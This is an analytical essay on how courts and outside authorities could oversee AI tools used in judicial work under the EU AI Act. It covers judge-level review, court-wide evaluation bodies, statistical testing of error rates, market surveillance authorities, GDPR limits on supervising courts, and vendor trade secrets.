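In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) considers what would happen if a court made the judges who use a high-risk tool responsible for overseeing it under the AI Act. These judges bring their own duties, skills, motivations and biases to the work, and Banks finds the task too big for them alone. Banks argues that keeping judges involved in a different way would meet the Act's requirements and protect fundamental rights more reliably.

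*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, proposes dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. These bodies would combine human design with human review. The combination could help if, for example, reviewers find that clerks often fail to notice arguments a drafting tool has omitted. A body with a say in the design could then have the tool list each party's arguments at the top of the draft, whereas a judge who noticed the same problem could only read more carefully.

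Green would put the main safeguard before an agency adopts a tool. The agency would first have to justify the tool in writing. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or can't be trusted, even if a person checked every output. It would also have to show that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish the justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the tool.

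Even an accurate tool could fail this test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened racial disparities. Wisconsin could hardly have adopted COMPAS under Green's rule, because nobody had validated it there.

The rule is hard to apply because a court can't easily show that its judges catch a tool's errors until they have used it. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly calls for tests of human oversight for every high-risk application under consideration. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which outlines a doctoral project at two Dutch universities, notes that such experiments are particularly difficult in courts, where a failure can harm litigants.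 Judges could safely review a tool's drafts for closed cases, but they would probably catch more errors than usual without the pressure of a full calendar. Green's approval might therefore work best in two steps, with permission for a limited trial first and a decision on wider use afterwards.

A court that already wants a tool may write the justification to support that choice. Public review would expose a weak justification only if somebody outside the court had the time and knowledge to assess it. A large public defender's office might have both, but in a small county perhaps nobody would.

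A court that set up a committee would still have to name individual members or staff as overseers, because Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to assign oversight to natural persons. Someone would also need the power to reject a single output during a case.

### What a body could see

Suppose a drafting tool misdescribes a precedent in 2 percent of its drafts, and an update raises this to 4 percent. A judge who uses it for 50 drafts a year and finds every error would see an average of one a year before the update and two after it. She could easily attribute the difference to chance. Even at the higher rate, she would find one error or none in about 40 percent of years.

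If 40 judges use the tool this much, they receive 2,000 drafts a year, and the number with errors rises from 40 to 80 after the update. Someone who collected error reports from every judge's chambers should notice the increase if clerks kept catching the same share of errors. But the new version might also write more convincingly, so clerks might catch a smaller share. The table assumes that they caught 60 percent of the errors before the update and 30 percent after it.

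| Drafts with errors, per 2,000 | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 80 |
| Caught and reported by clerks | 24 | 24 |
| Missed by clerks | 16 | 56 |

The reports would look the same in both years, although more than three times as many errors got past the clerks. A court-wide body would therefore have to test the tool directly. Because errors are rare, evaluators would need to check roughly 1,100 random drafts from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2 to 4 percent. If they used difficult closed cases instead, and the old version failed on 20 percent of them and the new one on 40 percent, about 80 cases would be enough. This would show that the tool had become worse, but not how often it fails in ordinary work.

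The tests have to continue for as long as the court uses the tool. Williams points out that an AI model's performance can change while its version name stays the same. An unchanged tool can also give outdated answers after a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case. Newer models don't necessarily make fewer errors either, since hallucination rates did not fall steadily across generations in a 2026 test by Liu and colleagues that Williams cites.

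Court-wide records could also show how differently judges use the same tool. If a court assigns bail cases at random, and one judge rejects 10 percent of the tool's release recommendations while another rejects 40 percent, a defendant's chance of going to jail depends heavily on which judge hears the case. AlgoSoc warns that judges may use their discretion over these tools unevenly, so that a court loses the consistency it hoped to gain. The gap alone doesn't show which judge is right, and a court-wide body would need records from before the tool arrived to tell whether the gap already existed.

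Some changes take years to appear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. As in Virginia, a body that evaluated the tool only in its first year would have missed the return.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would call a body that reviews combined results "over the loop" rather than in it. This kind of review can cover very many cases, but it finds harm to individuals late. If a judge evicts a tenant in March under an order that misstates the law, a quarterly review might find the error in June, after someone else has moved in.

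### New York's advisory committee

The New York court system created its Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts in April 2024. The committee wrote the court system's interim AI policy but does not test tools. Williams considers its part-time structure suited to issuing guidance rather than producing evidence.

Advice alone may not change much. In a 2026 Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though his or her firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams argues that such a policy requires verification but doesn't specify how much checking a particular tool and task need.

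Without central testing, individual courts and judges have to test the tools themselves. Court technology experts advise courts to find independent tests or run their own, and at least one New York judge improvised experiments on an AI tool's reliability while deciding a dispute. Williams objects that local tests are small and that everyone does them differently, so nobody can compare or combine the results. New York has some material for a better study, because its court system keeps judges' and staff members' prompts as institutional records, subject to audit and disclosure.

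Courts have good evidence about one kind of legal software, which finds relevant documents in large collections during a lawsuit. They have accepted it for more than a decade because lawyers can measure how much it misses. The set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and an error rate is the right way to judge the result. Computing researchers developed the tests and software, and lawyers supplied knowledge of the task.

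Williams hopes for similar cooperation on language models but warns that they are harder to test. Judges may disagree about what a good draft should contain, and one invented case in a filed order is a serious failure even if the tool performs very well on average. A court committee that hires researchers could start with questions with definite answers, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited case.

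The committee couldn't yet leave the checking to other software. The most sensitive detector in the test by Liu and colleagues found 83 percent of the errors researchers had inserted into legal briefs, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. The detectors reliably found nonexistent cases but not misrepresented ones, which clerks are also more likely to miss.

### People whose only task is evaluation

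In 2023, India's Supreme Court invited companies to build AI tools that would transcribe arguments before its constitutional benches and translate the transcripts. Verma (2023) recommended in *Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India* that the court appoint people with enough knowledge of AI whose only task would be to evaluate how the systems work. The company supplying the tools would also assign members of its own team to oversight.

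Verma treats transcription tools as high-risk, even though they don't recommend or draft rulings, because the rulings of constitutional benches bind every court in India. Small errors in court documents can matter a great deal. The Supreme Court had earlier dismissed two employees after the word "not" disappeared from an order in a case involving the businessman Anil Ambani.

Evaluators could find patterns that can't be seen from one courtroom. Verma wants to know whether a tool's accuracy varies with the speaker's accent, gender or region. If a tool made twice as many mistakes with speakers from one state, a judge who heard only a few of them each year would probably blame bad microphones or fast speech. Verma also calls for logs of the passages where the system's confidence was low, and for a public report that includes how much human oversight had reduced errors.

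A full-time evaluator has more time than a law clerk, who has to finish orders for a judge. But some tests require more than knowledge of AI. It takes a lawyer to recognize that a draft misstates what a court decided, and the translation project would have needed readers of many languages, since India's constitution lists 22. A court would therefore need to pair evaluators with people who know the work.

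Verma bases the recommendation on the proposed AI Act, not on a trial showing that dedicated evaluators find more errors. They plausibly would if they ran planned tests. If they only watched a screen for rare failures, they would probably lose concentration like anyone else. They should report to a body that includes judges rather than to the office that bought the tool, which might not welcome evidence that it chose badly.

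### From approval to withdrawal

Suppose a court wants software to draft orders in eviction cases. A court-wide body could oversee it in six steps:

1. The body reviews a written justification and approves the tool for this one task. The tool would need a separate approval before anyone used it to draft custody orders.
2. Judges and clerks check drafts for closed cases that contain planted errors. If they catch enough, a few judges use the tool in current cases, with a second person checking every order.
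3. The court logs the tool's version, the task, the prompt and the changes that people made to each draft.
4. Evaluators from outside the judge's chambers check a random sample of issued orders against the cited cases and the court file.
5. The body publishes error rates and privately tells each judge what the evaluators found in his or her orders.
6. The body suspends or withdraws the tool if its errors exceed a limit set before the trial.

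As Williams notes, the logs alone can't show whether people accept most drafts because the tool is reliable or because they are lenient. Courts can tell which from the independent sample in the fourth step. *Human oversight done right* recommends giving decision-makers feedback, as in the fifth step, so they can improve later decisions.

Setting the limit is hard. Langer and colleagues point out that effective human oversight is hard to check against a fixed standard. The body would therefore have to choose its own figure and decide what to do when the evidence is unclear.

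Suppose a court-wide body allows misdescribed cases in no more than 3 percent of issued orders. If evaluators find them in 9 of 200 orders, the rate in the sample is 4.5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2.4 and 8.3 percent. Because that range includes 3 percent, the body would keep using the tool under a rule that requires proof that a tool exceeds the limit before withdrawing it, but would suspend the tool under a rule that requires proof that it meets the limit. The second rule seems fairer because errors harm litigants. It is demanding, however, because even if evaluators found no errors, they would have to check 99 orders to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 3 percent.

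Judges should probably hold a majority on the body, since withdrawing a tool changes how they work. Their colleagues should choose them, rather than the court's management. The other members could include a law clerk who uses the tools, a statistician and a lawyer from a legal aid office, whose clients are among those whom errors hurt most. The technology office should supply information but not vote on whether to keep a product it selected. Fixed terms would make it harder for a chief judge to remove a member over an unwelcome finding, and publishing the reasons for each decision would let outsiders see how the members dealt with weak evidence.

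### Objections to a court-wide body

A body that knows how often each judge overrides a tool could put pressure on the judges who do it most, even without issuing an order. A judge who hopes for a promotion may start accepting the tool's recommendations once she learns that the chief judge receives the figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes the principle that overriding a system should not harm people's careers where managers measure how quickly they work.

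The court could reduce this risk by giving each judge her own figures privately, publishing only combined results and barring their use in promotion or discipline. But this secrecy could hide that one judge's overrides regularly jailed people who would have come back to court, which the public has a legitimate interest in knowing. In a court with three judges, even combined figures may reveal individual judges' records.

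A court-wide body can also dilute responsibility. When nine people approve a tool, each can later say that the others supported it or that the technical staff gave bad advice. Recording the vote and naming one person to act on each warning would help. If evaluators report in May that a tool omits tenants' defenses, and the court is still using it in September, the record should show who received the report and why that person did nothing.

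Small courts may not have enough staff time or orders to check the tools themselves. Checking one order with 15 citations could take two and a half hours, so checking 99 would take about 250 hours. A court with three judges that issues 60 AI-assisted orders a year would take 20 months to issue that many. Several courts could share a body, which would divide the work and provide a larger sample. But shared results do not always apply locally. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who uses a tool adapted to one state's law to write filings in another. The shared body could test for general weaknesses while each court checked a few orders against its own law. A court that cannot check even a few orders should use only tools whose errors staff can easily see.

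Institutional approval also does not relieve the judge of any duty in a particular case. A tool that misdescribes precedents in only 1 percent of orders may still have misdescribed one in the order on her desk, and the tenant is entitled to a judge who has considered his defense. Approval may even make judges less careful, because they assume the committee has already found the problems. Green's warning about a false sense of security applies equally to a committee that approves tools without finding their faults.

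A court can also test its committee. It could give the evaluators outputs from a deliberately degraded version of the tool and see whether they notice. It could also publish how many problems the committee found before a litigant or journalist did. If that number is still zero after three years, either the tools are unusually good or the committee is not working.

### Blaming a judge for a system she doesn't control

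Leaving everything to the judge carries the opposite danger. Suppose a vendor updates a drafting tool, and the new version starts citing rules from other states. The technology office knows about the update but tells nobody. The next morning a judge signs an order that relies on one of these rules, and an appeals court later reverses it and criticizes her by name.

She is partly at fault if a quick look at the citation would have revealed the wrong state. But she didn't choose the tool, approve the update or know that it required extra care. Blaming only her would be the blame-shifting that Green criticizes, and it would give the vendor and the technology office little reason to do anything differently next time.

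Correcting a decision is a separate matter from blaming the judge. The losing party should be able to have a wrong order reversed whoever caused the error, and in that sense the judge has to answer for the order because it is hers. Discipline should depend on what she knew and could have done. A judge who signs an order without looking up its citations has neglected a check she could have made, as the California appellate court found in *Campos v. Munoz*. A judge is much less to blame if the court told her that a research tool was reliable for finding controlling cases and the tool then left one out without warning.

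A court-wide body would make this distinction easier to apply because it would keep records. If it had warned judges in writing that a tool often omits defenses, a judge who relied on the tool anyway could not claim ignorance. If the body knew and failed to warn them, most of the fault would lie with its members. The records would also give members a reason to protect themselves by sending a warning for every minor fault. Judges who receive 50 warnings a year will probably stop reading them, so the body would have to decide which faults are serious enough to report.

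### Separating the judge's work from the tool's

A court could also divide a case into smaller tasks and give each one to either a tool or a person, so that a judge and a tool don't work on the same decision. Software might schedule hearings, put a finished judgment into the right format and remove names before publication. The judge would find the facts, apply the law and write the reasons without the software.

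The case for this division is that human review can lead a court to accept tools it would not trust to work alone. A court that would reject software for deciding eviction cases because it got many of them wrong might still accept it for drafting, since a judge reads every draft. If the judge then approves most drafts without close reading, the software effectively decides many cases, with weaker safeguards than the court would have required for an automated system. Judges who mostly edit drafts may also lose practice in working out legal answers themselves, which would make them worse at finding the tool's errors.

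Some tools are much easier to separate from the judge's work than others. If a program extracts every date from a file, the judge can check the dates against the documents. Summarizing a file requires choices about what to leave out. A tool that answers a question about the case, such as whether a landlord gave proper notice, applies the law to the facts, and one that drafts an order does this throughout. The court would have to decide openly whether a person or the software should do each of these shared tasks. The law generally reserves the decision itself for a judge, so a strict division would rule out most AI drafting of judgments.

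This would be simpler to oversee, because evaluators could test a tool on a narrow task with a known answer. But the line is not always clear. A search program only retrieves cases, yet the ones it ranks first may shape the judge's view of the law. The court would also lose some benefits, since people in the Spanish experiment judged criminal cases better with the AI's help when the AI was right.

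Risk scores are the tools for which it is hardest to decide who should have oversight. Predicting whether a defendant will return to court is a different task from deciding whether the risk justifies jail, so a court could leave the prediction to the tool and the decision to the judge. In practice, judges also make their own predictions, and in the mid-Atlantic city this mostly made decisions worse. But if judges were strictly barred from questioning the prediction, a judge would have to accept a score she thinks is wrong, even when the criminal record shows that someone miscounted the defendant's days in jail.

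## Who outside the court may supervise its AI?

A court-wide body can find faults that one judge would miss, but its members belong to the court. If they discover that a drafting tool misstated the law in 300 eviction orders, the court may have to reopen those cases and explain why it approved the tool. That gives them a reason not to search thoroughly. An outside regulator has no such reason, but it is usually part of the state, which is a party to nearly every criminal, tax and asylum case. If it can inspect or switch off the tools judges use, it may gain influence over their judgments. European law lets outsiders supervise the tools but tries to prevent them from interfering in judges' decisions.

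### Which authority supervises court tools

Each EU member state names market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI Act. For high-risk systems in the justice system, Article 74(8), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires the state to name either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions EU law sets for data protection authorities in criminal justice. These conditions mainly concern independence, so a justice ministry would probably not qualify, but a body inside the judiciary might.

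The authority's work must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or otherwise interfere with what they do in their judicial capacity. Under the next paragraph of the article, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI in EU institutions, but not in the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, when it acts in its judicial capacity. Lawmakers gave national courts no such exemption and instead limited what their supervisor may do.

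The Commission's AI Office has no general role in supervising AI in courts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the office sole authority over many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but excludes systems for the administration of justice. If the developer of a large language model sold courts a drafting tool built on that model, a national authority would normally supervise the tool.

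### How outsiders learn about a tool

The Act requires public authorities to register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database before they start. Under *Article 49* (European Commission), entries for policing and migration go into a section that only the Commission and the authorities named under Article 74(8) can read. Entries for AI used in the justice system are not restricted this way, so anyone should be able to find out that a court uses a drafting tool. A defense lawyer could also look up a risk score if it counts as a tool that helps a judge interpret facts, but not if it counts as a law enforcement tool.

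The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, but not the duty to register them. Courts will therefore probably have nothing to register before December 2027.

Article 27 requires a court to report the results of its fundamental rights assessment. These give the authority more detail, including the court's description of how people will check the tool. If the court promised that a second clerk would read every draft, the authority can ask whether one does. Private entities that provide public services have the same duty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. A nonprofit scored defendants for a court in San Francisco, and one that did the same for a European court might need to make an assessment too.

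The amendments let a court copy or cross-reference parts of its data protection assessment that already meet an Article 27 duty. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the Article 27 assessment to data protection. A data protection assessment would cover, for example, whether the vendor stores case files securely, but perhaps not whether the tool's drafts leave out tenants' defenses.

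Article 77 originally let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equality law, demand documents about a high-risk system directly. Under the amended text, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or the court without undue delay. EDRi counts Article 77 among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate. But the amended article covers "any information or documentation" instead of documentation alone, and the bodies keep any power that other laws give them to make direct requests.

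Under the European Commission's *Article 77*, if the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were violated, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system and must be closely involved in the test. The article has no exception for courts. But an equality body that suspects a court's tool of discrimination then depends on that authority, which may be cautious about anything that could look like interference with judges.

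### Data protection and the Dutch press files

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to courts. But under Article 55(3), data protection authorities are "not competent" to supervise how courts handle personal data when acting in their judicial capacity. This limit protects judicial independence, and member states should be able to give this supervision to bodies within the judicial system (Recital 20).

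*X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Case C-245/20), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2022, shows how far this exclusion reaches. At a hearing before the Dutch Council of State in October 2018, a journalist approached a party, Z, and his representative, X. The journalist had papers from their case file that showed X's address and Z's national identification number. The Council's communication department gave reporters copies of such papers on the day of a hearing and destroyed the copies that evening.

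X and Z complained to the Dutch data protection authority. It replied that it lacked jurisdiction and forwarded the complaint to a commission that the administrative courts had set up that year. The commission passed it to the president of the Council's judicial division, who had earlier described the practice to X in a letter. He treated the complaint as one about his letter, consulted the commission and published a new policy on access to files.

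X and Z challenged the authority's refusal. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court of Justice held that a court acts in its judicial capacity when it lends papers to reporters so that they can follow a case. Recital 20 protects judicial tasks "including decision-making," and the Court reasoned from the word "including" that the protected tasks must extend beyond deciding a particular case. It added that judicial independence generally requires courts to work free from outside instructions or pressure.

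Z also argued that Article 55(3) was invalid because it removes the usual supervisor without obliging states to provide another. The Court answered that lawmakers had ruled out only external supervision. This answer is only partly reassuring, because recital 20 permits an internal body but does not require one.

Custers, Louis and colleagues (2022), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, examined how courts in 30 European countries were supervised in mid-2020, before the ruling. In most of them, the data protection authority still oversaw courts' administrative work, but some countries exempted courts as a whole. Some of these countries left courts with little or no supervision, and others gave the task to the justice ministry, which threatens the separation of powers. In Denmark, the president of each court ensures that its judicial work complies with data protection law. Custers and colleagues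 conclude that a data protection authority may not supervise a court's judicial work even if the court agrees.

A country could therefore choose its data protection authority to supervise court AI, although the GDPR bars that authority from supervising judges' use of personal data in their "judicial capacity." Nobody yet knows whether the Court of Justice would read that phrase as broadly in the AI Act. Both laws use it to protect independence, which favors an equally broad reading. But the Act's category for justice consists largely of tools that help judges decide cases. If the authority could not supervise any use of these tools, it could hardly enforce the Act's duties on courts.

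### A complaint about a triage tool

Suppose that in 2028 a German social court uses software to rank benefit claims by urgency. A woman whose payments stopped in January waits seven months for a hearing. Her lawyer notices that other clients who wrote their own claims in poor German also waited long, and suspects that the software ranks such claims too low.

Someone first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. The Commission exempts software that only sorts claims by type, but this tool evaluates the facts of each claim, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. If the vendor disagrees, it still has to register the tool and document its reasons, which the national authorities can ask to see.

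The market surveillance authority could then test the lawyer's suspicion without involving a judge. It could take 200 closed claims, write a fluent and a clumsy version of each with the same facts, and run both through the tool. If the tool ranked the clumsy version lower in 90 pairs, higher in 30 and equally in 80, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. An equality body could request such a test and help plan it.

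The woman might also make a data protection complaint that the tool recorded savings she doesn't have. If lending papers to reporters is part of a court's judicial capacity, choosing which claimant a judge hears first almost certainly is too, so her complaint would have to go to a body within the judiciary, if Germany has one for such complaints, or to the court itself. But if the vendor had kept the claims to train its own products, the data protection authority could probably investigate, because the vendor is not a court and would be using the data for its own purposes.

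None of these authorities can order the court to hear the woman next week. Her lawyer would have to ask the judge for an earlier hearing, and could challenge a refusal only where national law allows it.

The hardest question is who may investigate how the judges used the ranking. Suppose they could move urgent claims up the list but did so in only 12 of 4,000 cases. That total would help the authority find out whether human oversight works as the court promised in its impact assessment. Examining a record of what each judge did in each case would come much closer to supervising the judges. The Act does not specify at what point between the total and the full record interference begins.

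### Which authorities the member states have named

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many were late. The European Commission may start infringement proceedings against states that missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states in March 2026. By 17 June, artificialintelligenceact.eu listed the position on authorities as clear in nine states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria, for instance, had not yet appointed a market surveillance authority. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies.

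CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that number on the Commission's initial list, and the law firm expects that the final list may include judicial authorities. A litigant can't tell from this total whom to contact about a court's tool. An equality body in a state without a working market surveillance authority has nobody to send an Article 77 request to.

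The choice could cause conflict where judges already have their own supervisor. Under Bulgaria's data protection law, the Inspectorate to the Supreme Judicial Council supervises how courts handle personal data. If Bulgaria named its data protection authority to supervise court AI, two bodies could examine the same tool in the same court, the inspectorate for its use of personal data and the authority for its errors. Giving both tasks to the inspectorate would avoid this, if it met the Act's conditions, but then no body outside the judiciary would supervise the courts' AI.

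### What other outside controls can see

American courts have no regulator for AI with powers like these. The table compares the main alternative forms of outside control.

| Control | What usually starts it | What it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A party notices an error | One decision and its record | Patterns, and errors no party notices |
| Judicial conduct body | A complaint about a judge | The judge's behavior | Faults in a tool that a careful judge could not have found |
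| Legislature | A scandal or a budget request | Policies, costs and courts' explanations | Errors that nobody has made public |
| Independent auditor | A contract, or the auditor's own research | Whatever data the court or vendor provides | Anything outside that access |
| Litigant | The litigant's own case | The output and sometimes the facts behind it | The tool's workings and other people's cases |

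Of these, only an appeal can correct the decision, as happened when the Fifth Circuit vacated the Mississippi injunction. But appeals are a poor way to discover that a tool is faulty. Suppose a drafting tool puts errors into 80 orders a year. If losing parties appeal one order in ten and notice the error in a quarter of those, only two appeals a year will mention an error. Different panels may hear those appeals and treat the errors as unrelated. The triage tool might never come up on appeal, since its ranking affects when a judge hears a case and leaves no trace in the judgment.

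Judicial conduct bodies can punish a judge who signs drafts without reading them. They are less suited to faults that come from a vendor's update or a technology office's decision, because the people responsible are not judges.

Legislatures can ask questions that litigants can't. The Mississippi judge disclosed his law clerk's use of AI only after a senator wrote to him. A legislature can also refuse to pay for a tool until the court shows that it works. But when politicians question a judge about one controversial order, the judge may reasonably take this as a complaint about the result, and the same politicians vote on the court's budget.

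Audits are the form of outside supervision least threatening to judges, because an auditor can study thousands of cases but has no power over any of them. But an auditor hired by the court depends on it for future work, and one nobody hired may not get the data. A court could reduce the first problem by letting another body choose the auditor and by promising in advance to publish the findings.

### Trade secrets

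Vendors often keep secret how their tools work. In *Loomis*, the defendant could dispute the facts behind his COMPAS score, but not the weight that the company's formula gave them. A defendant's interest in knowing how a tool works is stronger than the vendor's legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying it, because a judge may rely on the result when setting the sentence.

The AI Act gives access to the market surveillance authority instead of the litigant. Under Article 74, providers must give the authority full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test it, as far as the authority's work requires. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. It must keep what it learns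 confidential. The woman in the triage example could therefore learn that the tool ranks clumsy claims too low, but Article 74 gives her no right to see why.

Source code would often be of little use to her anyway, because she could learn little from a language model's code about why it omitted an argument from a draft. She could learn more by changing a few words in her claim and rerunning the tool, which would not reveal a secret formula. A court could reserve the right, in its contract with the vendor, to let parties rerun the tool on corrected or altered facts. For a simple risk score, the court could insist on a published formula, since the Public Safety Assessment is widely used even though its formula is public.

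Many companies that sell legal tools build them on another company's language model, so they may not hold the information an authority wants. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the seller needs to comply, and a company that breaches this duty can be fined. The duty does not apply to free, open-source components other than general-purpose models.

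### Inside or outside the judiciary

The case for a supervisor inside the judiciary is strongest where supervision means reading judges' queries. Before deciding a tax case, a judge may ask a research tool for the weak points in the government's argument. A state agency that could read that query might learn which way she was leaning. Even if it read the query only after the judgment, she might stop asking such questions in cases against the state. A supervisor inside the judiciary keeps her queries away from the government, but not from senior judges who influence her career.

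The main argument for an outside supervisor is that courts may be reluctant to admit their own mistakes. In the Dutch case, the president of the judicial division handled a complaint about a practice that he had confirmed in a letter. He changed the policy, but if he had decided that nothing was wrong, the data protection authority could not have stepped in. A court president who had approved a faulty AI tool would have even more reason to find nothing wrong. An outside authority can also compare many courts that use the same product, while each court sees only a few of the product's errors.

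Neither kind of supervisor necessarily has the expertise it needs. Romania first gave data protection to its national ombudsman, which reported in 2004 that it had no specialized staff. A separate authority then took over. A judicial council without statisticians would similarly lack the specialists to supervise AI.

Tests on closed or invented cases don't raise the concern about judges' queries, because they reveal nothing about what a judge is thinking. An outside authority could run these tests without threatening anyone's independence, so the case for excluding it from them is weak. The case for denying it access to logs from pending cases is much stronger.

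An outside order to stop using a tool is harder to classify. If the authority orders a vendor to correct or withdraw a faulty product, it gives the judges no instructions, although they lose the tool if it is withdrawn. But a court system that builds its own software is also the provider under the Act. The authority would then have to demand the source code from the courts and order them directly to withdraw the tool.
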